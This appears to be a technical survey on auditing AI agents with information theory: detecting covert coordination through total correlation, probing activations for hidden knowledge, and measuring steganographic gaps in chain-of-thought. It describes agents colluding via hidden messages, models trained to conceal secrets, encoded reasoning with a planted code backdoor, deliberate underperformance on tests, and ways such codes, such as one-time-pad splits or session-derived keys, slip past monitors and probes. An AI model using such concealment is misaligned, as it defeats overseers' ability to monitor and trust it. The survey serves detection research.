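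Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020), in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds*, proposed estimating each term of this chain separately. They also proposed a tree, which repeatedly splits the variables into halves. For four variables, the tree gives

TC = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₃;X₄) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃,X₄)

Both splits are exact, so any error comes from estimating the terms. Cheng and colleagues tested four estimators on four-dimensional Gaussian data with true values from 2 to 10, using 4,000 batches of 64 samples at each value. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE underestimated the true values. CLUB, which compares how well a model predicts each Y from its own X and from other samples' X, overestimated them. The tree suited the first three, whose critics work best when both sides have similar dimensions. The chain suited CLUB, which then had to predict only one variable at a time.

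The low and high estimates may not bracket the true value, because CLUB guarantees an upper bound only when its prediction model is accurate, and an auditor cannot easily check that. InfoNCE also limits how large the low estimate can be. With a batch of 64, each term can reach at most 4.2 nats, so three terms could add up to 12.5. If nearly all the dependence falls in one term, as it does with parity, the limit on the total is 4.2 nats in practice.

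Chen (2023), in *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds*, ran the same four estimators on four-dimensional Gaussian data whose true total correlation ranged from 1 to 10. The errors and the variance both grew with the true value. For true values above 5, the errors also correlated positively, at about 0.5 to 0.6, with the share of the total that came from the term joining the two pairs of variables.

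Chen blames a hidden reweighting of the samples in the split, but this explanation is doubtful because the split holds exactly for every distribution. A more likely cause is that the joining term is then large, and estimators of this kind get worse as mutual information rises. Chen also trained a neural network to correct the estimates, using the estimators' training curves on distributions with known answers. The network greatly reduced the errors, but only on more Gaussian data.

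Neither set of experiments shows whether these estimators would detect a pad. Covariances between pairs of variables fully determine the dependence in Gaussian data, but the pad has no dependence between any pair of variables.

### A million joint states

Suppose each of the bank's ten agents chooses one of four actions in every round. The group has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible joint states. If the agents act independently and choose each action equally often, their individual entropies sum to 20 bits. The joint entropy is also 20 bits, so the total correlation is zero.

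An auditor who records 10,000 rounds and counts how often each joint state occurs will get a very different answer. The estimated joint entropy cannot exceed log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, so the estimated total correlation is at least about 6.7 bits. Even with as many rounds as there are possible joint states, the estimate would be about 0.8 bits.

Testing for dependence takes far less data than measuring it. The auditor can shuffle each agent's actions across rounds, independently of the other agents. This preserves how often each agent chooses each action but breaks any link between agents. Estimates from the shuffled data have the same upward bias as the estimate from the real data, so a real estimate well above the shuffled ones is evidence of dependence.

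For example, number the actions 0 to 3 and suppose the tenth agent always makes the ten numbers add up to a multiple of four. The true total correlation is 2 bits, and only 262,144 joint states can occur. Among 3,000 rounds, about 17 pairs will match in all ten actions, compared with about 4 pairs in the shuffled data. More matches lower the estimated joint entropy and raise the estimated total correlation, so the test will usually detect the link. The auditor can run the test without knowing the rule, but must observe all ten agents.

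The shuffled data must also preserve whatever the agents legitimately share. If the agents all sell when the market falls, shuffling across days will make ordinary reactions look like coordination.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Researchers have measured total correlation in systems of language models, but no published study appears to have used it to find a hidden message.

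The closest measurement of behaviour is in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to combine several models' judgements efficiently. They asked eight classifiers whether responses from a safety dataset were unsafe, calling each classifier 100 times on each of 20 prompts. Across prompts, the correlation between two classifiers' answers reached 0.69. With the prompt held fixed, the average correlations lay between −0.10 and 0.15.

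They then estimated the total correlation of all eight answers on each prompt and compared it with shuffled data. One prompt out of 20 showed dependence at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance. Separate calls that cannot communicate should give this result. It also shows how much apparent coordination a shared prompt can produce, and that fixing the prompt removes it.

With eight yes-or-no answers, 100 calls can be enough to detect a strong link. If the answers were evenly split and the eighth were always the parity of the other seven, about 39 pairs of calls would match on all eight answers, compared with about 19 if the answers were independent. The test would be much weaker on prompts where each classifier nearly always gave the same answer.

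In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured total correlation in the instructions given to agents rather than in the agents' behaviour. Their method repeatedly rewrites a prompt that gives a team of coding agents their roles, instructions, rules for sharing information and workflow. The estimated total correlation among these parts fell from 4.84 to 3.63 nats over four versions, after the researchers subtracted the value for shuffled data and the effect of the shared task.

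Lee and colleagues interpret this as less repetition between the parts. They computed the figures from text embeddings with a Gaussian formula and describe the result as a proxy for redundancy. The same formula would give zero for a one-time pad.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested synergy between agents more directly. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses or communicate, and learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions.

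One measure asked whether the group's current error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did:

I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. A positive value indicates synergy, although redundancy between the agents can make the value negative even when synergy is present. After correction for bias, the average over many groups was clearly positive. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so an auditor examining a single group would probably have found nothing.

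Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, but the definitions used can give positive synergy for unconnected agents that follow their own habits. To guard against this, Riedl compared the results with data in which each agent's sequence was shifted in time, which preserves the agent's habits but breaks its alignment with the others. Because the games were short, the analysis was limited to two levels per guess and to pairs and triplets of agents. Measurements on groups this small would miss a parity rule involving all ten agents.

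The agents in this game had no private channel, so the synergy cannot be evidence of secret messages. The shared feedback was enough to coordinate them.

### Looking for covert coordination

When an auditor knows what information the agents might be passing, a simple measure can work better than reading the transcript. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) includes an experiment in which researchers had agents collude at blackjack. Card counters keep a running tally that shows when the remaining cards favour them. The agents passed this count to a partner, the "Big Player", who was supposed to bet more when it was high.

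The correlation between the Big Player's bets and the count averaged 0.416 over the collusion runs. For honest players, it was −0.020 in the same runs and −0.037 in runs without collusion. A language model that read the public conversation was of no use as a monitor. Qwen3-32B flagged 1 of 20 collusion runs and none of the 20 honest ones, while Gemma-4 31B flagged all 20 collusion runs and 19 of the honest ones.

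The correlation test worked because the researchers knew which variable to look at. But a player who counted cards on their own would produce the same correlation without receiving any message.

Logs from real deployments rarely offer such an obvious variable, so auditors have to search many pairs of agents. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) applies permutation tests to logs of agents' edits. It advises building the pool of pairs for the shuffled comparison before filtering the data by any true label, because filtering first can select pairs that already look coordinated and make the comparison unfair. The study also excluded hub pages from its tests, since heavily used pages can make unconnected agents appear to be working together.

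*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a more general detector for agents that belong to different companies, where nobody can inspect all the models. The detector would use a neural network to estimate the mutual information between each agent's outputs and an outcome such as the winner of an auction. It would combine this estimate with tests that shuffle the agents' identities and statistics on wording, timing and tool use. Runs without collusion would set the alarm threshold. An adversary would keep changing its code to escape detection.

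All the performance figures in Ghanem's paper are labelled as placeholders for experiments still to come, so the paper proposes a detector but provides no evidence that it works. The mutual information estimate can also miss dependence, as with the one-time pad. If two agents' outputs determine the winner only through their parity, each agent's output alone has zero mutual information with the outcome.

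Looking at groups of agents closes that gap but greatly enlarges the search. In *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics*, Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues (2026) built simulated networks in which two nodes jointly influence a third, so the right answer was known. Several information measures detected the joint influence when it was strong enough, but identifying which nodes were involved became harder as the number of candidates grew. There are 12 ways to choose a pair and a target from four nodes, 360 from ten, and 485,100 from a hundred.

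Sánchez and colleagues also warn that purely pairwise mechanisms can produce statistical patterns that look like group interactions, and that a weak response does not rule out a group interaction.

The bank's auditor could make the search smaller by giving one agent a random secret bit and testing whether the actions of the other nine depend on it. That requires nine tests for single agents and 36 for pairs. If the first agent uses a one-time pad to split the bit between two others, only the test on that pair will reveal it. If it splits the bit among all nine, the auditor has to test all nine together.

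## Evidence on knowledge a model holds but does not state

Tests of what agents write and do can detect only information that reaches their outputs. Hidden knowledge is information about a secret that a model's activations contain beyond what its text reveals, or I(S;A|T) > 0, where S is the secret, A the activations and T the text. To support a claim of hidden knowledge, researchers usually train a probe, a small decoder that predicts a property from a model's activations.

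### Training a probe

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know whether the assistant's activations reveal the first digit of a planted PIN. The auditor runs the assistant on several thousand prompts with different PINs and records the correct digit and the activations at one layer and one token for each run. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the ten digits and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the correct digit tends to get a high probability. The auditor then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts.

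The best linear probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues trained identified the PIN digit correctly 97.8% of the time. If they drew the PINs uniformly, Fano's inequality implies that the activations contained at least 3.1 of the digit's 3.3 bits.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat all probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. The probe acts as the decoder, and its average log loss gives the Barber–Agakov lower bound on I(S;A). A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

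### The input already contains the information

The same paper proves a result that makes high mutual information much weaker evidence of what a model knows. A model computes its activations from its input, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about any property than the input does. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, the activations determine the input, so they contain exactly as much information about the property as the input does.

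In a set of questions about who wrote various books, each question has one right answer, so the question determines the author and the mutual information between them equals the author's full entropy. A model's activations also contain all of that information, even if its weights are random, because a decoder with unlimited resources could recover the question from the activations and look up the author. High mutual information between the activations and the right answer therefore doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

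Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT's activations reveal about each word's part of speech in eleven languages. They compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, so BERT's use of context added only 0.16 bits of information.

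BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. BERT's true value cannot be lower than fastText's, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText numbers. The probe had too little training data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a decoder can extract information, and that ease of extraction needed a rigorous definition.

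### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. The auditor first chooses a family V of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best decoder in the family:

H_V(S|A) = the minimum over f in V of E[log 1/f(S|A)]

H_V(S) is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve without seeing the activations. Usable information is the difference:

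I_V(A→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|A)

The decoder family V must include decoders that ignore the activations A, so usable information is never negative. It is zero when A and the secret S are independent, and it equals the mutual information when V contains every possible decoder. For a planted secret, the auditor can choose a family that includes a decoder that always outputs the secret's known distribution. Usable information is then the highest Barber–Agakov bound that any decoder in V can reach, and it can't exceed the mutual information.

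Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose one layer of a model represents the key and the message of a one-bit pad as two separate numbers. A linear probe can do no better than give each possible value of the secret a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer computes and stores their XOR, a linear probe can read the secret directly. The usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

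Xu and colleagues give an example based on RSA, a cipher with a public encryption key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the original text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the message. But ordinary language-processing methods find plenty of usable information about the topic in the original and almost none in the encrypted text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues use a similar example in *Conditional probing* (2021) to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that decrypting a document is useful even though it adds no mutual information, and that a language model does comparable work on its input. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

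Usable information also comes with a guarantee for finite samples. Suppose the logarithms of the decoders' probabilities always lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N samples then differs from the true usable information by at most

4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

R_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its decoders can fit random noise in N samples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Xu and colleagues derive the full bound for linear predictors of continuous quantities when the weights and data are limited in size. If both variables are vectors of length 1 or less, about 120,000 samples bring the error below 0.1 nats with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions.

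This doesn't conflict with the ceiling that McAllester and Stratos proved, because the guarantee is about usable information, which can exceed the mutual information when a family of decoders can't represent the secret's distribution. For example, the imitation has only four million passwords, so the mutual information is at most 21.9 bits. Decoders that start by treating all 128-bit passwords as about equally likely could still find nearly 128 usable bits.

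### Separating the model's work from the probe's

A powerful probe may succeed because the probe itself has learned to work out the property. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each English word a random tag, the same in every sentence, from the set of 45 they used for parts of speech. A probe can learn these random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They trained probes to predict both kinds of tag from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks "selectivity".

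| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe did almost as well on the meaningless task as on the real one, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

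Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that in information theory there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information. They are right if the goal is to bound mutual information. But an auditor who wants to show that the model has worked something out needs to know whether the probe found the information in the model or learned the task itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

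For example, suppose a probe predicts from the assistant's activations whether a payment card number has a valid check digit. Either the assistant has checked the number, or the probe computes the check itself from the digits encoded in the activations. To test for the second possibility, the auditor can train the same kind of probe on an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty that the assistant has no reason to compute. If the probe learns that rule equally well, its success with the check digit is not evidence that the assistant checked the number.

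The auditor also has to account for what the text reveals, but subtracting the text probe's result from the activation probe's can give the wrong answer. Suppose a secret has two bits, the text reveals only the first, and a linear probe can read only the second from the activations. Each source provides 1 bit, so the difference is zero, even though the activations reveal a bit that the text does not.

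Hewitt and colleagues' method, conditional probing, avoids this. The auditor trains one probe on the text alone and another on the text and activations together. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(A→S|T) = H_V(S|T) − H_V(S|T,A)

In the example, the text leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the text and activations together leave none, so the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using the word itself in place of the text. Plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself faded, and that the information from context persisted much deeper.

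The results of conditional probing still depend on the family of decoders. If a linear probe can't extract the secret from the text but a stronger decoder could, the results will wrongly suggest that the secret is available only from the activations.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure ease of extraction by the amount of training data that a decoder needs. Their Bayesian mutual information is

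I_θ(A→S|d) = H_θ(S|d) − H_θ(S|A,d)

The first term is a decoder's average loss on new data after it has learned from the dataset d without the activations, and the second is its average loss after learning with them. With unlimited data, the measure converges to the mutual information if the decoder can represent the true distribution, and to usable information if it can't.

Bayesian mutual information can be negative when there is little data. For example, suppose an untrained decoder initially assumes that two unrelated fair coins match two-thirds of the time. Its average loss when predicting the first coin is 1 bit without the second coin's result and 1.08 bits with it, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.08 bits.

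Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this measure against the amount of training data, from a single example to a whole annotated collection. On an English grammar task with few examples, representations from BERT and two related models made the probes' predictions worse, because the probes overfitted the representations' many dimensions. In part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors eventually came close to fastText in English but needed far more data. An auditor can plot the same curve for a secret. If a probe needs only a few dozen runs to predict the secret, the model probably represents it in a simple form, but a probe that needs a million runs may be doing most of the computation itself.

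### Facts that models recognise but don't produce

The best-known measurement of hidden knowledge is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge using rankings instead of bits. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, K, is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Random scoring would give a K of about 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1.

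K depends on the scoring method. An external method can use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, whereas an internal method can use the model's activations. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and included the one it produced when always choosing the most likely next token. The correct answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it. They used another language model to label which answers were correct, and its labels matched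 human checks more than 99% of the time.

They compared three external scores with one internal score. The external scores were the probability of the model generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the model calling the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer.

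One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, compared with five for the model's own verdict, three for generation probability and two for the length-adjusted version of generation probability.

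The probe gave the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These figures compare ranking scores, so they don't mean the models hold 40% more facts than they state. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

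Using the probe to choose among the generated answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

"Hidden" here means that the models did not express the knowledge. Nobody had trained them to withhold these facts, and the prompts for Llama and Mistral asked them to do their best to find the answer. Gekhman and colleagues treat the gap as a limitation in how models generate text and compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

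The comparison's weakness is in its external scores. One good internal score is enough to show what the activations reveal, but the definition requires it to beat every possible external score. The researchers tried only three external scores and trained none of them, whereas they trained their probe on 2,000 questions with known answers. A decoder trained on the output probabilities, or on the wording of questions and answers, might narrow the gap. An auditor faces the same difficulty when subtracting an upper bound on what the text reveals.

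### How much of the gap requires access to activations

One experiment shows that a model's answers can contain no information about a property even though its output probabilities contain plenty. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but the model answered YES to all of them. Because its answers never varied, they had zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with the correct verdict.

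A linear probe on the activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96.4% of the time, including for logical structures missing from its training data. The activations therefore contained information missing from the answers, which satisfies the inequality for hidden knowledge. But comparing the model's probabilities for YES and NO gave the right ranking 88.7% of the time without a probe. The model favoured YES so strongly that it answered YES even for the conclusions it rated least likely to be valid. Counting an answer as YES only when YES led NO by a larger margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model reached about the same accuracy without this adjustment.

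In larger versions of the model, the probe's advantage nearly disappeared. In the version with 8 billion parameters, the output probabilities gave the right ranking 98.0% of the time and the probe 98.9%. Whether knowledge counts as hidden therefore depends heavily on whether T includes only the model's words or also its output probabilities.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared only rankings, which don't depend on a threshold. Their external scores also included the model's verdict on each answer, which is close to the YES-or-NO comparison. The tasks also differ, since the logic problems provided every premise in the prompt, while the factual questions required the model to recall something from training. Villuri and colleagues say their findings are untested on natural tasks.

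Their second criticism is more relevant to such studies. They had models write conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the probes ranked correct conclusions above incorrect ones about 82% of the time. A classifier given only ten visible features of the answer, such as length and format, did so about 95% of the time. Many of the incorrect answers were fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names, which limits such clues but doesn't rule them out.

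A probe may also be detecting that a question is hard rather than anything particular to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question.

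On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The three models often succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% in mathematics. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had none in mathematics. This suggests that models hold some private information about whether they can recall a fact, but that most of what these probes detect is available to any similar model.

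### Models trained to keep a secret

None of these experiments involved deliberate concealment. To study it, researchers have trained models to give hints about a secret word they must never say. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) examines such models with the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. In a model whose secret word was "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never said it. The logit lens isn't trained, so it can't have learned the word from labelled examples, as a probe might.

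However, the hints also reveal information about the secret word. In the same study's baseline, another model guesses the word from the hints. To show that the activations reveal more than the text, an auditor has to compare guesses made with and without the activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with three models that each keep a different type of secret. In the hint-giving case, an auditing model guesses the word either from a prompt and reply or with the help of tokens extracted from the activations.

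Mutual information is also hard to measure in these models because each has one fixed secret word, so the auditor needs many models with different words. The twenty models in the study of activation oracles would let an auditor demonstrate at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about which word a model was hiding.

### What a failed probe rules out

A null result from a linear probe shows only that linear probes trained on that much data can't read the secret at the layers and tokens tested. In the pad example, a linear probe finds zero bits at the first layer, but a small neural network could learn the XOR and recover the whole secret.

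In one test by Villuri and colleagues, even the probe performed poorly. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. For paths of four to six moves, linear probes ranked true positions above false ones only 58% of the time, and the output probabilities did so 54% of the time. The researchers class this as a case where the model has no verdict to reveal. But the moves in the prompt determine the right answer, so by Pimentel and colleagues' argument the activations do too. A sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the moves from the activations and add them up.

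Such a decoder could succeed even if the model had not worked out the ant's position, because the decoder would do the addition itself. Stronger probes therefore reduce the risk of missing knowledge but increase the risk of crediting the model with the probe's own work.

A model that encrypts its secret could defeat every feasible decoder that lacks the key, but weaker concealment may be enough to defeat the probes an auditor uses. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained models so that probes scored near baseline while the secret could still be recovered from the text. However, the probes detected the secret again on a different set of test data.

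## Experiments on hidden content in a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check this text for misbehaviour, often using a second model as a monitor. The check fails if the text carries information that only the model that wrote it can use. If the bank's assistant reasons before it replies, the auditor can examine its reasoning as well as its replies.

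### Why normal reasoning has no agreed cover distribution

Cachin's test needs a cover distribution, which is the distribution of text with no hidden content, but an auditor cannot collect clean samples of reasoning without already knowing which ones are clean. An auditor with the suspect model's weights can compute the exact probability of any text the model might write, but if the model has learned a code, that distribution already includes the code and cannot serve as the cover distribution.

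Reasoning from another model is a poor baseline because styles differ. In June 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model's reasoning was denser, harder to interpret and fuller of jargon than that of earlier models. OpenAI's o3 has produced odd sequences of words in its reasoning, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues say it is unclear whether these are harmless or an attempt to encode information. A detector calibrated on older models might flag both. Asking a language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious has the same weakness, and it misses codes that look ordinary, such as one that hides information in the choice between numbered and bulleted lists.

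### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues compare how much the same written reasoning helps different readers, because hidden content should help the model that wrote it more than it helps a reader who can't decode it.

To measure that help, they generalise usable information, the reduction in log loss that a text allows the best decoder in a family to achieve. They replace log loss with any score the auditor cares about, such as accuracy, because log-probabilities from different models are hard to compare. The result is

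I_V(T→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,T) − U_V(Y|X)

X is a task, T is the reasoning text, Y is the correct response, and U_V is the highest average score any decoder in the family V can reach. If the score is the log-probability of the correct response, the formula gives ordinary usable information.

The auditor computes this gain for two readers. The receiver is the suspect model, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

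Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalised gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel does not get. If the reasoning raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75.

Because the receiver holds the key, this comparison can in principle expose even a message hidden with perfect security by a one-time pad. The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on its length, so one hidden bit that settles the answer produces a large gap and a thousand irrelevant bits produce none.

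Reasoning text usually meets the method's three conditions: the auditor can replay it to both readers, score their responses safely and see its effect during the test. But a model that left itself an instruction for next month would pass, because the instruction would have no effect during the test. The replay must also preserve the key to any hidden code. If the bank's assistant derives its key from the customer's session number and the test prompt omits that number, the receiver cannot read its own code and the gap between the readers is zero.

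### Measuring the gap for known codes

The simplest experiment used Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote reasoning for school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The receiver saw the original text, and the sentinel saw a copy in which the researchers had enciphered each word with a fixed probability. When the sentinel was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no enciphered words to 1 with all of them. This shows that the measure responds to the amount of unreadable text, but the receiver never had to decode anything.

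In the next experiment, the researchers trained three models on the coin puzzle, which asks whether a coin ends up heads or tails after a series of flips. One model reasoned in plain words, and the other two reasoned in code. The first of these wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The second could write either "Sun" or "East" for heads, and either "Moon" or "West" for tails.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
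|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |

Reading the four-codeword model's reasoning raised that model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points, the two-codeword model's by 37, and the plain model's by about 4. When a model served as its own sentinel, the gap was close to zero. The gap was 0.29 in one pairing and 0.70 in another, even though the sentinel lacked two codewords in both, so the number of unknown codewords does not predict how much a reader will miss. In the 0.29 pairing, the sentinel already knew the other half of the code.

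In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that substitutes pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem and add a backdoor triggered by a particular input, and the readers had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap widened as the number of training examples grew from 2,000 to 6,000. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share patterns that help them read each other's ciphers, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards limited its performance.

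The gap should be zero for the loan summaries from the first section, because anyone can read their tone. However, the normalised gap for predicting the loan decision was −1.00. Both readers were equally accurate after seeing the summaries, but the untrained model had started from a lower base, so its accuracy rose by about 22 points, compared with 11 for the trained model. Although training had taught the model to vary its tone by nationality, the summaries did not help either reader predict nationality, so a model can apparently write a signal that it cannot read back when asked directly.

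This experiment adapts a 2025 one by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained their model for much longer. Their model first used tone in the same public way and later switched to a private code that did produce a positive gap.

### How the choice of reader and task changes the result

The gap can also be negative just because the sentinel is weaker. In the Rot13 experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained more than the 14B model from lightly enciphered reasoning because it had more to learn from the text. This effect could hide a real code. Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90%, and 20 of those 30 points come from hidden content. If the open content alone raises a weaker sentinel's accuracy from 30% to 60%, both models gain 30 points and the gap is zero.

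The opposite error occurs when the sentinel could read the text but fails to in the test. The definition calls for each reader's best possible score, but the experiments mostly relied on prompting, which may not reach it. When the researchers made sentinels reason longer about the two-codeword model's text, the gap shrank, and they worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads. A gap that persists across several strong sentinels is therefore better evidence of a code than a gap found with only one.

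The suspect model might also underperform on purpose. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that this is harder here than in most tests, because a model that ignored its own reasoning would look odd. To close the gap exactly, it would have to match the sentinel's score, but the auditor can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels.

The choice of task matters just as much. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so when the researchers enciphered reasoning without first spelling out the numbers, sentinels could still use it to answer the questions, and the gap stayed near zero. They had also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts, and when the task was to identify those texts, the gap rose sharply with the amount of enciphering. An auditor who tested only the answers would have found almost no gap in the same texts. The researchers recommend using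 a set of tasks based on specific threats, but such a set leaves out any threat nobody thought of.

### Mutual information between reasoning and answer

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that needs no second reader. It studies how strongly a model's reasoning T and its final answer F depend on each other once the prompt X is known, written I(T;F|X). The aim is to find out when this dependence helps a monitor that reads the reasoning to predict some property B of the answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

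If B depends only on the prompt and the answer, then

I(T;F|X) = I(T;B|X) + I(T;F|X,B)

Here I(T;B|X) is the information the reasoning gives about cheating, and I(T;F|X,B) is the other information it gives about the answer. If the left side is zero, the reasoning gives no information about cheating beyond what the prompt gives, so a positive value is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring to help. For example, a model might toss one coin to decide whether to cheat and another to decide whether to call its main variable "total" or "sum". If its reasoning mentions only the variable's name, the reasoning and the answer share 1 bit, but the monitor gets no information about cheating.

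The paper also limits how much the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy over reading the prompt alone:

accuracy gained ≤ √( 2 I(T;B|X) )

with the information in nats. If the reasoning carries 0.005 nats about cheating, it can add at most 10 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property the gain can never exceed 50 points, so the bound rules nothing out once the information reaches 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits.

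A real monitor may gain far less than the bound allows. The researchers divide this shortfall into an "information gap", when the monitor misunderstands how the reasoning leads to the answer, and an "elicitation error", when the monitor would misjudge the answer even after seeing it. A private code creates an information gap. Using the suspect model as its own monitor removes that gap, but the auditor then has to trust the model's reports.

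The ideal monitor in this theory has unlimited computing power. Suppose a model always solves a certain equation correctly, but only if it writes out the steps. The prompt then fixes the answer, so H(F|X) = 0 and I(T;F|X) = 0. This is an exception to the paper's claim that reasoning a model needs for a task must share information with its answer. The ideal monitor learns nothing about the answer from the steps because it could solve the equation itself, while a real monitor might learn a lot. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis leaves out how easily a monitor can decode the information.

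To estimate I(T;F|X), they have the model produce 16 reasoning texts and answers for each prompt. For answer fᵢ with reasoning tᵢ, the estimate is

log [ π(fᵢ|tᵢ,x) / ( (1/16) Σₖ π(fᵢ|tₖ,x) ) ]

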